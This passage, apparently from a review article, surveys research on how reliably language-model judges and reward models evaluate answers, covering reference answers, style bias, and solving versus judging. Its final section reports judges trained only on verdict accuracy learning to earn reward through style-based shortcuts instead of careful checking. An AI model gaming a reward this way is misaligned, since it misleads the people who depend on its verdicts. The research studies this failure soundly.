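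There is a similar pattern over time, with scores rising more on correctness than on preference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 67% on preference and 68% on correctness in the original PPE results from 2024, while Kimi K3 scored 70% and 81% in 2026. This comparison is approximate because Cao and colleagues used a smaller selection of PPE's pairs.

Their selection procedure may also have favoured judges that tend to agree with Qwen3.5-27B, which they used to screen the pairs. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 81.2% on JudgeBench, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.7 trillion, scored 71.4%. The JudgeBench scores come from just 154 pairs, and verdicts that a program couldn't read counted as errors.

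Scores change in the same direction in both studies, but their levels differ too much to put them in one ranking. The judges in *JudgeProfile* averaged 62.1% on MT-Bench, while every judge in Norman and colleagues' study scored at least 78.8% on it.

### Single-order scores, familiar questions and harder pairs

A judge's score from seeing each pair once isn't comparable with its score from seeing each pair in both orders. GPT-4o scored 66.7% on JudgeBench in the 2026 study, which showed each pair once, but 56.6% in 2024, when Tan and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and required the combined verdict to be correct. The stricter scoring in 2024 probably explains most of the ten-point difference, rather than any improvement in GPT-4o.

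The earlier conversion for Skywork's LLM judge can be reversed to give a rough two-order score from single-order accuracy. For a judge that never calls a tie, this score is its single-order accuracy minus half its reversal rate. GPT-4o-mini scored 67.6% on JudgeBench and reversed 38.0% of its verdicts, so its two-order score would be about 49%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score would drop by only about one point.

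Norman and colleagues measured reversal rates for six of the seven judges that did better on correctness than on preference. By this estimate, five of the six would still score higher on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench under two-order scoring, though Kimi K2.5 would do so only barely. The sixth, GPT-oss 120B, would score about a point lower on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

Repeating a comparison with the answers in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts on such repeats, but swapping the answers reversed 36.7% of its verdicts on JudgeBench. Other judges are less stable even on repeats. In Yagubyan's study, which varied the order at random over 50 repetitions, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common choice, so small differences between single runs mean little.

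Contamination could also explain part of the reversal. JudgeBench has been public since 2024, so newer judges may have been trained on some of its answers. Frick and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for PPE. PPE's preference part is easier to update because Chatbot Arena keeps collecting votes on new questions. Neither 2026 study tested its judges on newly written correctness pairs, which would be the most direct check for contamination.

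Even without contamination, JudgeBench may have become too easy. Many questions that were difficult for GPT-4o are probably easy for the strongest judges of 2026. Having a stronger model write the answers would probably make the pairs harder, as it did when Tan and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Strong judges still struggle with closely matched answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested judges on sets of answers from six models of very different strength and on sets written entirely by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Judges were inconsistent about three times as often on the Gemini 2.5 Flash sets, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 failed to keep a consistent preference in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. Many of the requests had no single correct answer, so the result doesn't measure correctness directly, but it suggests that the gap could reopen on new correctness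 pairs written by a model as strong as the judge.

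## Testing whether the judge could solve the problem itself

Without a reference answer, a judge may check a solution only about as well as it could produce one. That would explain why GPT-4o falls so far behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on JudgeBench but matches it on MT-Bench. A judge would need to be able to solve a hard problem to pick the right solution, but usually not to pick the answer people prefer.

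### JudgeBench's solver test

Tan and colleagues tested this idea by giving four models the questions behind the JudgeBench pairs. The table compares the percentage of questions each model solved with the percentage of pairs it judged correctly.

| Model | Task | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Solving | 48.7 | 53.1 | 58.9 | 73.8 | 54.6 |
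| | Judging | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Solving | 61.0 | 62.2 | 60.7 | 88.1 | 64.6 |
| | Judging | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Solving | 48.1 | 63.3 | 67.9 | 66.7 | 57.7 |
| | Judging | 55.8 | 54.1 | 69.6 | 50.0 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Solving | 33.1 | 42.9 | 37.5 | 64.3 | 40.3 |
| | Judging | 49.4 | 42.9 | 64.3 | 26.2 | 47.1 |

(The paper lists Llama's solving scores for reasoning and maths the other way round, but only the order shown here corresponds to whole numbers of questions.)

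Overall, three of the four models were almost exactly as accurate at judging pairs as at solving the problems, and Gemini was seven points better at judging. The gaps were much larger within individual subjects. All four models were worse at judging code than at writing it. Claude solved 37 of the 42 coding problems but judged only 27 of the pairs correctly. In maths, all four were better at judging than at solving, GPT-4o by 16 points and Gemini by 27, but the difference was only three problems for Claude and one for Llama.

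Tan and colleagues suggest that logical errors in maths are easier to spot than errors in code. Another possible reason is that a maths problem usually has one final answer, which the judge can compare with its own. Two correct programs can look completely different, so having written one is little help in checking another. Language models can still judge code, as OpenAI's o3-mini got all 42 coding pairs right at its highest reasoning setting.

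The close match in the overall scores is weaker evidence than it looks. The prompt required each judge to write its own answer before comparing the two candidates, so solving was already part of judging. Tan and colleagues had also kept only questions that GPT-4o got right some of the time, so its solving score was bound to land somewhere in the middle. Finally, guessing would score up to 33% on the pairs under two-order scoring but only about 10% on exam questions with ten options, so the same percentage on both tasks doesn't indicate the same skill.

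Average scores can't show whether a model judges well on the same questions it solves. A generally stronger model would do better at both judging and solving, even if the two had little to do with each other.

### Solving and judging the same question

*S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared solving and judging question by question, using correctness pairs from PPE. Models that solved more problems were better judges on average. But even when a model had solved the problem, it picked the wrong answer in 15% to 35% of pairs, depending on the model. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once can fail on the next attempt. *S2J* attributes the gap between solving and judging to models solving problems less well when asked to judge.

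Judges can also often recognize a better answer that they couldn't produce themselves. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had models compare two revisions of an answer, one written with a user's feedback and one without. The judges preferred the revision with feedback 87.7% of the time on questions where they could improve the answer unaided, and 72.2% of the time where they could not. The drop supports the explanation, but 72.2% is still far above the 50% expected from guessing.

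Results from judging one answer at a time need more careful interpretation. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 judges on 21 tasks using F1, a score that rises as a judge accepts more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. On college-level exam questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 91 on those it had answered correctly itself and 35 on the others.

Most of that gap comes from the answers rather than the judge. Questions the judge can solve tend to be easy, so other models usually answer them correctly, and all 11 judges tended to accept answers. The share of exam answers they marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. Once Lin and colleagues controlled for whether the answer was right, the link between solving a question and correctly judging answers to it was weak.

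A weak link between solving a problem and judging answers to it is partly expected, because a judge that gets the problem wrong will still reject most wrong answers, as long as they differ from its own.

### A model of judging by re-solving

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) formalized the explanation in *Competence, Not Accuracy*. In their model, the judge solves the problem itself and accepts a candidate answer only if it matches the judge's own. The judge finds the right answer with probability $c$. Otherwise, it is equally likely to give any of the $k-1$ wrong answers, where $k$ is the number of possible answers.

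The judge accepts a right candidate only when its own answer is right, which has probability $c$. To accept a wrong candidate, the judge must be wrong too, with probability $1-c$, and must have landed on the same one of the $k-1$ wrong answers:

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right}) = c \qquad\qquad P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}) = \frac{1-c}{k-1}$$

Suppose a judge can solve 60% of a set of four-option questions. It accepts 60% of right answers and $0.4/3$, or about 13%, of wrong ones. In a pairwise comparison, its own answer matches the right candidate 60% of the time, the wrong candidate 13% of the time, and neither of them the remaining 27%. If it then flips a coin, its accuracy is

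$$0.60 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.27 \approx 73\%$$

If the judge could solve only 25% of the questions, the rate expected from guessing, it would accept right and wrong answers equally often, so its pairwise accuracy would be 50%. With free-text answers, two independent wrong answers almost never match, so the judge that solves 60% of the questions would reach 80% pairwise accuracy.

The model also fits the similar solving and judging scores on JudgeBench. Suppose a judge reaches the same answer in both orders and declares a tie when that answer matches neither candidate. It then earns credit only for the problems it solves, so its two-order score equals its solving rate, $c$.

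These figures are upper limits, because models often make the same mistakes. If the judge in the example made the same mistake as the candidate every time it was wrong, it would accept 40% of wrong answers instead of 13%, and its accuracy on pairs would fall from 73% to 60%. Shared mistakes could explain why GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed at a disadvantage when judging JudgeBench pairs they had written.

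Chen and colleagues limit the model to questions with a single right answer, judged without a rubric or outside evidence. They accept that checking an answer is easier than solving the problem when a quick test is available, such as checking the units or one step of a proof.

To test the model, they had two Claude judges rate answers written by Haiku, the smaller of the two. For each judge, the table shows how often it could solve the questions, the highest score possible under the model, and its actual score. The score is the percentage of the time the judge rates a right answer above a wrong one, counting ties as half, so 50 is chance.

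| Questions | Judge | Solved | Highest score allowed | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research maths, five options | Sonnet | 26.7 | 54.2 | 48.9 |
| Factual, free text | Sonnet | 56.7 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Factual, free text | Haiku | 63.3 | 81.7 | 63.4 |
| Graduate science, four options | Sonnet | 62.6 | 75.1 | 73.5 |
| Graduate science, four options | Haiku | 54.0 | 69.4 | 79.4 |

Haiku exceeded the limit on graduate science. Chen and colleagues had only one answer to each of these questions, so they had to compare right answers to some questions with wrong answers to others. A judge can do well on such comparisons just by scoring easy questions higher. When they instead compared answers to the same question on the factual set, Sonnet's score fell from 85.5 to 73.5. Pairwise tests avoid this problem because both answers respond to the same prompt. Seeing a worked answer may also have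 helped Haiku solve the problems.

A judge that guessed would usually stay under an upper limit, so this is an easy test to pass. The maths result is more informative, because Sonnet solved barely more than the 20% expected from guessing and could not tell right answers from wrong ones. Four judges from other companies solved 8% to 21% of the maths questions and scored 31 to 57 when judging answers to them, which is also close to chance or below it. On the factual questions, these four solved 33% to 80% and scored 67 to 80.

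Published test scores can overstate how many problems a judge can solve. Sonnet correctly answered 84.0% of the graduate science questions it finished, but 62.6% of all the questions.

### Supplying the right answer

A more direct test is to give the judge a reference answer and see whether its errors disappear. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) did this with 160 finance questions written by financial professionals and 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered the questions, and three experts marked each answer as correct or incorrect. The researchers dropped answers without a clear verdict and built 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer from different models.

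Five of the models then judged the pairs in both orders. They had either no reference answer, their own answer, or a correct answer written by a person. The table shows the judges' agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa), split by whether the judge could answer the question itself.

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Own | Human | Could not answer: no reference | Own | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
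| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did much worse on the questions it could not answer, and a correct reference recovered most of the loss. The questions and answers were the same in both conditions, so harder questions or subtler mistakes can't explain the improvement. This is the best evidence that not knowing the answer causes a large share of reasoning errors. It doesn't show that judges normally solve the problem themselves, because a judge given a reference can check the answers against it, however it would have judged them otherwise.

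A judge's own answer helped when the judge could solve the problem, but was useless or harmful when it could not. The correctness of the reference matters more than who wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, judges using its expert-approved answers reached a kappa of 0.61, compared with 0.69 with human references and 0.46 with none. Deliberately wrong references lowered kappa to 0.21. Wrong references are also a risk in practice. Krumdick and colleagues checked the reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the 40 MT-Bench questions and found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15 of them.

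Sun and colleagues found a similar effect on PPE's pairs. Strong and weak judges all reached about 95% accuracy when the prompt included the right answer.

Newer judges still need a reference answer when they can't work out the answer themselves. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) wrote 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a group of published devices. They computed the correct answers from 45,441 device records. Six question-answering systems produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. Judges marked each answer separately, so the results don't measure pairwise comparison.

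Claude Opus 5.5 reached a kappa of 0.982 when it had the computed answer and a rule for how close a match had to be, but only 0.557 without them. Its raw agreement without them was still 84.9%, but a judge that rejected everything would have scored 79.6%. Adding up to eight passages from the scientific literature raised its kappa only to 0.576, since eight passages aren't enough to calculate a median over hundreds of papers. Without the answer and the rule, the kappa of Qwen3-14B, a small open model, fell from 0.673 to 0.087.

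Opus 5.5 lacked the data in this test, so its errors do not necessarily show an inability to reason. But its verdicts were unreliable when it could not find the answer independently. Without the reference, it rejected 30.7% of right answers and accepted 11.1% of wrong ones. These errors largely cancelled out, so its estimate of the systems' overall accuracy was still close to the truth (23.0% against 20.4%).

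### When the judge rejects the reference

A correct reference helps only if the judge uses it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told 13 judges to mark answers against them. For example, if the reference answer was changed from the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon to "Joyce John II", the judge should mark an answer naming Joyce John II as correct and one naming Buffon as incorrect.

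On basic science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with randomly swapped ones, the score a judge would get by rejecting every answer. The judges' most common error was rejecting answers that matched the swapped reference. Accuracy hardly changed when the swapped reference agreed with a judge's own knowledge, so the judges could do the task but favored their own knowledge over the reference when the two conflicted.

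Clearer instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop on these questions from 49 points to 34, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66. Larger models were not consistently better, but GPT-5 lost at most three points on each of the four sets of questions.

Judges are sometimes right to ignore a reference. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges recognize that a reference was wrong and still grade the answer correctly. But a user who supplies an up-to-date fact or a company's own rule needs the judge to follow it. Lee and colleagues swapped in strange false references, and the drops were usually much smaller when the false reference was plausible. Judges also followed the reference more readily on facts that change quickly, which is reassuring for users who need to correct a judge's outdated knowledge.

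### When checking is easier than solving

Some solutions are much easier to check than to find. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but multiplying 89 by 97 to confirm them is quick. A judge may also spot an error in a written solution without knowing how to solve the problem. This could be why Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 64% of JudgeBench's maths pairs correctly but solved only 38% of the problems.

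*JudgeBoard* (Bi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) found that models that are better at solving problems also tend to be better at judging answers, but that two large Qwen3 models judged competition maths much better than their published solving scores would suggest. The comparison is loose because the judges marked single answers as right or wrong, a task where guessing scores 50%, whereas guessing the answer to a maths problem scores almost nothing.

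The weakest judges in the same study, however, evidently accept answers without checking them against a solution of their own. Llama 3.2 3B accepted almost all the right algebra answers and also 97% of the wrong ones. If it had compared each answer with its own, often mistaken, solution, it would have rejected most of them. In a pairwise comparison, weak judges still have to choose one answer, so they must choose on some other basis.

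### How weak judges can still rank models

Unreliable verdicts can still produce a good ranking. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) had between 10 and 27 models answer questions with known answers from each of five public tests. A small judge, gpt-oss-20b, then compared pairs of answers without seeing the correct answer. They converted its verdicts into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry formula. On four of the five tests, this ranking correlated above 0.9 with the ranking by true accuracy, and only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order.

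A simple calculation shows how errors can average out. Suppose model A answers a share $a$ of the questions correctly and model B a share $b$. When exactly one of them is right, the judge picks the right one with probability $q$. When both are right or both are wrong, it flips a coin. Then

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{2} + \left(q - \frac{1}{2}\right)(a - b)$$

If A is right 70% of the time, B 60%, and the judge 60%, A wins 51% of comparisons on average. That lead is tiny, but A will lead on average with any judge that does better than chance. A would come out ahead about 74% of the time over 1,000 questions, and about 98% over 10,000. A judge that is right 90% of the time ($q = 0.9$) would give A a lead four times as large, so it would take only about a sixteenth as many comparisons to be equally sure of the order.

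This works only if the judge's errors are random. Suppose the judge slightly prefers B's style and picks B in 52% of the comparisons where both answers are right or both are wrong. If the models' mistakes are independent, such comparisons make up 54% of the total, and the judge's preference is just enough to put B ahead. Adding more questions would then only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

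In Remeli and Hardt's study, about 58% of comparisons were between two right or two wrong answers. These carried some information, since a ranking based on them alone put about 16% of model pairs in the wrong order on average. But leaving them out gave a similar or better ranking on three of the five tests. Some models kept repeating themselves after giving their final answer. The judge favored answers without this repetition, and the models that repeated themselves were usually the less accurate ones. Part of the information in these comparisons therefore came from the repetition, not from checking the solution, and that part might disappear if developers trained weak models to stop repeating themselves.

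On the four tests with high correlations, gpt-oss-20b answered the questions better than at least half of the models, so it wasn't a weak judge there. SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, is a better test of weak judges because gpt-oss-20b answered only 4.9% of them correctly. It put about 20% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 38% when it marked answers one at a time and 50% for a random ranking. Phi-4, which answered 4.5% correctly, put about 42% of the pairs in the wrong order, only slightly better than random.

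*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested 30 judging setups on AI agents that operate phones, and also found that more accurate setups produced better rankings. The correlation between accuracy and ranking quality was 0.89, so individual errors still affected the rankings after averaging. In the solar-cell study, where judges marked answers separately, averaging did not correct Qwen3-14B's errors. Without reference answers, the model ranked the worst of the six systems first, although that system was right only 4.2% of the time.

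Even a perfect ranking doesn't show whether the best model is any good, and many uses of judges depend on individual verdicts. In a small experiment by Chen and colleagues, a judge that was no more accurate than chance on research maths decided which changes to keep in an AI agent's written instructions. The agent then solved 23.8% of the test questions, compared with 35.0% when the researchers kept changes at random. They ran each version only twice, but both runs with the judge scored lower than both random runs.

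## Testing whether the judge follows style instead of correctness

A judge that can't tell which solution is right may go by how the answers look. Reward models learn from answers that people liked, and people often like detailed, neatly laid out answers. Favoring those features helps on preference pairs, where the label partly reflects them, but on correctness pairs it helps only when the better-looking answer is also the right one. In the earlier coat discount example, a judge that rewards numbered steps and bold type would pick 48 euros over the correct 50.

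Rewriting the answers in a different style, without changing which one is correct, can help show whether a judge's errors come from weak problem-solving or reliance on style. If the judge errs only because it can't solve the problem, its error rate should stay about the same, but if it follows style, it should do better when the correct answer looks more polished and worse when the wrong one does.

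### How RM-Bench separates content from style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly 40 reward models this way, on 529 maths prompts, 228 coding prompts, 129 factual chat prompts and 441 safety prompts. For maths and code, GPT-4o answered each prompt several times, and a program selected one correct and one incorrect answer. In one coding pair, the task is to round to the nearest whole number, with halves going away from zero, so 14.5 should become 15. The incorrect answer uses Python's built-in rounding function, which turns 14.5 into 14, and includes a false claim that this function meets the requirement.

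For chat, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and then a version with a factual error, and people checked both. The safety prompts include 284 harmful requests, where the better answer refuses, and 157 harmless ones that sound alarming, where the better answer helps.

Each answer comes in three styles. GPT-4o's original answers were usually long, with headings, lists and bold type. GPT-4o then stripped the formatting to make a plain version, and summarised that to make a short one. Within a style, right and wrong answers have nearly the same length. The short maths solutions, for example, average 319 tokens when correct and 321 when incorrect.

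Pairing each of the three correct versions with each of the three wrong versions gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three normal comparisons, both answers have the same style. In the three easy ones, the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in the three hard ones, the wrong answer does.

In one chat example, a factual error changed a reward model's score much less than an added clause did. URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 points to a sentence correctly explaining that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement", which makes the sentence false, lowered the score to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the false version's score to 4.66, above that of the correct sentence.

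### What a score below 50% means

The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the reward models and for an imaginary judge that ignores content and always prefers the more elaborate style.

| Judge | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 84.6 | 72.2 | 50.2 | 69.0 |
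| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6 | 67.1 | 34.9 | 63.5 |
| Always prefers elaborate style | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Skywork had the highest average of all the models, but on hard pairs it chose the wrong answer slightly more often than the right one (46.6% accuracy). It usually preferred the correct answer when the styles matched, so on hard pairs the wrong answer's style must have outweighed its error.

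The Bradley-Terry formula can convert these accuracies into score differences. An accuracy of 74.7% with matched styles corresponds to a lead of about 1.08 points for the correct answer, and 46.6% when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style corresponds to a deficit of about 0.14. The more elaborate style therefore raised the wrong answer's relative score by about 1.22 points, slightly more than correctness raised the right one's. These estimates are rough because the calculation treats all pairs as alike, although they differ.

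The overall hard score also understates the problem, because it averages four subjects with very different results. Across all three levels, Skywork scored 95.7% on safety, 69.5% on chat, 60.6% on maths and 54.5% on code. To average 95.7% on safety, it must have scored at least 87% on the hard safety pairs. The other three subjects must then average about 29 to 33% on hard pairs, which fits the published figures of 28.4% for maths and 30.7% for code. Skywork's overall code score is close to the 50% expected from guessing because it was right about two-thirds of the time on the easy and normal pairs and wrong more than two-thirds of the time on the hard ones.

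Style doesn't account for all of Skywork's errors. It was wrong on 25.3% of the pairs with matched styles and 53.4% of the hard pairs, so nearly half of its error rate on hard pairs would remain without any difference in style. Unlike Skywork, SOLAR was most accurate when the correct answer was the plainer one.

The hard pairs differ in more than style, because a summary also drops information. In chat, the short correct answers average 40 tokens and the formatted wrong ones 489, and a reader might reasonably prefer a full page with one mistake to a single correct sentence. Missing information can't be the main reason Skywork scored only 30.7% in code, where the averages are 503 and 658 tokens. RM-Bench also covers only length and formatting. Liu and colleagues noticed that one reward model strongly preferred code without explanation, which their three styles don't measure.

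They also checked whether the scores predict training results, using four reward models and the four chatbots trained on them. Chatbots trained on reward models with higher accuracy on hard chat pairs tended to have ratings that depended less on style. Across maths, code and safety, the correlation between test scores and the chatbots' results was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. With so few models, neither correlation is statistically significant.

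### Newer judges on RM-Bench

RM-Bench scores have risen a great deal since 2024, mainly in maths and code. The figures in the next table come from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The last judge listed is their own.

| Judge | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.2 | 67.5 | 63.6 | 91.7 | 72.5 |
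| RM-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 74.2 | 91.8 | 74.1 | 95.4 | 83.9 |
| Principles-Qwen32B | 80.4 | 92.0 | 77.0 | 95.5 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained on human reasons | 74.9 | 95.5 | 84.4 | 93.6 | 87.1 |

The published figures for the newest judge don't separate easy from hard pairs, but since it averages 95.5% on maths, it must score at least 86.5% on the hard maths pairs, even if it is perfect on all the others. Skywork scored 28.4% on those hard pairs. The gain over Skywork on chat is much smaller, at about five points, and chat is now the newest judge's weakest subject.

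Cao and colleagues tested their 21 judges on 286 hard pairs that set the plainest correct answer against the most elaborate wrong one. The judges averaged 65.1% accuracy. Kimi K3 and Muse Glimmer 30B came first with 83.6%, and four judges scored below 50%, with Mistral Small 24B lowest at 29.7%. Gemma 3 27B scored 46.9% and the newer Gemma 4 31B 81.5%. Even the best judges preferred the elaborate wrong answer about one time in six, though some of those errors may come from missing the mistake rather than from liking the format. Telling these causes apart would require testing the same pairs in matching styles.

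### Removing the question and cutting steps

Another way to test what a judge relies on is to hide or change part of its input. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this with four reward models trained on correct and incorrect maths solutions, so human preferences can't explain the results.

In one experiment, a small Llama model with 1 billion parameters answered each question from four maths tests eight times, and a reward model picked one of the eight answers. The researchers used two reward models, one trained to judge the final outcome and one trained to judge each step. The table shows the average percentage of questions for which the selected answer was correct.

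| What the reward model saw | Outcome model | Step model |
|---|---|---|
| (No selection, one answer only) | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Solution without the question | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Question and second half of the solution | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Question and first half of the solution | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Solution with another problem's question | 24.0 | 23.2 |

When the question was removed, both reward models kept more than two-thirds of the benefit of selecting among eight solutions. All eight answered the same question, so the question itself could not distinguish them. Solutions also often restate the problem, and an arithmetic slip makes a solution worse whatever the question was. The test shows that the reward models could rank the solutions from their text alone, but not whether they relied on sound reasoning or a confident style.

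Replacing the question with one from another problem made the reward models' selection of solutions useless. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that reward models score a solution's consistency with the question instead of understanding the problem. But a perfect judge would also fail this test, because every solution is wrong for the substituted question.

The same objection applies to a test that replaced the numbers in the question with random ones. For one 1.5-billion-parameter reward model, this changed the scores more than removing the question did, especially on simple word problems. If a question about 3 boxes becomes one about 7, a solution that still uses 3 is no longer correct, and its score should fall. The result shows that the model's scores depend on whether the numbers in the solution match those in the question, but it doesn't show whether the model would give a lower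 score to a solution that uses the right numbers and calculates incorrectly.

Cutting steps reveals more about how the reward models work. The scores changed a lot when the researchers removed everything except the final answer, which wouldn't happen if the reward model solved the problem itself and compared final answers. With the second half of each solution missing, including the final answer, the outcome model still raised accuracy from 24.8% to 32.6%, so it evidently identified promising attempts from their opening steps. Good opening steps are evidence of a correct solution, but a well-written wrong solution has them too.

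A more decisive test would change one number in a solution and carry the error through every later step, leaving the solution fluent and complete but wrong. RM-Bench's normal pairs come closer to such a test than any of these experiments do.

### Noticing a quality and giving it weight

A judge may prefer a well-formatted wrong answer because it missed the mistake, or because it noticed the mistake and gave formatting more weight. Cao and colleagues tried to separate the two. Besides asking each judge which of two answers was better overall, they asked which answer had more of each of 87 qualities, such as correctness, clarity, empathy and detail. They asked about every quality separately and in both orders, for 50,013 pairs. Then they fitted a formula that predicts a judge's overall choice from its own verdicts on the qualities:

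$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1 d_1 + \dots + w_{87} d_{87})}}$$

Here $d_1$ records which answer the judge rates higher on the first quality, $w_1$ is the weight of that quality in the judge's choices, and $b$ is a constant. If the judge misses an error, its $d$ for correctness is wrong, but if it detects the error and still gives formatting more weight, $d$ is right and the $w$ for correctness is too small.

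Two judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the individual qualities, while random answers would agree on 50%. But they agreed in only 66.0% of cases on final-answer correctness and 64.2% on factual accuracy, the qualities that matter most for correctness pairs, compared with 91.5% on harmfulness. When judges disagree about a solution, they often disagree about whether it is correct, not just about how much correctness should count. This fits better with judges being unable to solve the problem than with their giving style too much weight.

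Two judges can make the same mistake, though, so their agreement doesn't show that they are accurate. A judge's overall preference for an answer may also lead it to rate that answer as more correct. The figures seem sensitive to wording, because agreement was 89.2% on hallucination rate, which is hard to distinguish from factual accuracy.

A judge's choice also depends on how much weight it gives each quality. Cao and colleagues found that even when two judges agreed on at least 20 qualities and contradicted each other on none, they chose different winners in 14.5% of cases. The rate was 17.1% on RM-Bench and 9.8% on JudgeBench. We would expect weights to matter more on RM-Bench, because its pairs were designed to set style against correctness. Each judge's weights were stable across the two halves of the data, and some were strange. Gemma 3 27B, which scored below 50% on the hard RM-Bench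 pairs, gave empathy more weight than correctness.

### Why new weights nearly solve RM-Bench

If a judge detects the right qualities but weights them badly, better weights should correct its verdicts. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's answers about the 87 qualities and learned new weights for them from part of each dataset's labels. On the remaining RM-Bench pairs, average accuracy rose from 65.1% to 94.4%. Several judges reached 99.7%, and Mistral Small rose from 29.7% to 94.1%.

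In every one of these pairs the plainer answer is correct, and the longer answer is correct in only 3.8% of them. Always picking the shorter answer would therefore score about 96%, more than the average judge with its new weights. The formula could have learned to penalise length and formatting without using correctness at all, so the result doesn't show that the judges had recognised the correct answers all along. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that the result covers only one of RM-Bench's style combinations. On all nine together, always picking the plainer answer would be no better than guessing.

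On JudgeBench, where right and wrong answers have almost the same average length, the new weights lowered average accuracy from 73.2% to 70.9%. Kimi K3 fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. Fitting 87 weights to only 463 training pairs probably contributed to the drop, but the result also suggests that JudgeBench had no easy pattern to exploit. On the correctness pairs from PPE, accuracy rose by about eight points. Verbose answers were more often wrong there, so length may have helped too.

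A comparison with fine-tuning, which changes the judge itself, gives another hint that weights aren't the whole problem. With 256 labels per dataset, new weights did better than fine-tuning for all four judges. With all the labels, fine-tuning did better for three of the four, by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Fine-tuning can improve what a judge notices, which new weights can't, but it can also learn weights that vary with the question.

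### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A judge that follows style will often be right, because good style and good content usually go together. Accuracy can't distinguish it from a judge that checked the content, so Wang and colleagues measured the reasons that judges give. They took a dataset in which experts had compared answers and explained their choices, and used GPT-5 to split each explanation into separate points. Each judge then listed five reasons before its verdict, and another model counted how many of the experts' points appeared among them. A judge's rationale consistency is the average share of the experts' points that appeared in its reasons.

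OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one example, a user wants advertisements for an app called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Both judges correctly preferred the second answer. The rationale from o3 was that the first answer broke the limit and never named the app. The rationale from o3-mini cited the second answer's emoji and the words "Under 100 Characters" in its heading, without checking the length.

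The best of the 19 judges reached only about 0.4. A judge may have good reasons that the experts didn't list, so this score doesn't mean that 60% of its reasons were bad. The reasons a judge writes down also may not be what produced its verdict. The comparisons are mostly about preference, so they only indirectly show how judges handle correct and incorrect solutions.

Training gives stronger evidence. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 judges with a reward only for the correct verdict, rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, and reasons based only on style became more common. The judges had learned to earn the reward without careful checking. Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", a term usually used for models that hide their aims, but nothing in the experiment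 suggests that the judges intended to deceive.

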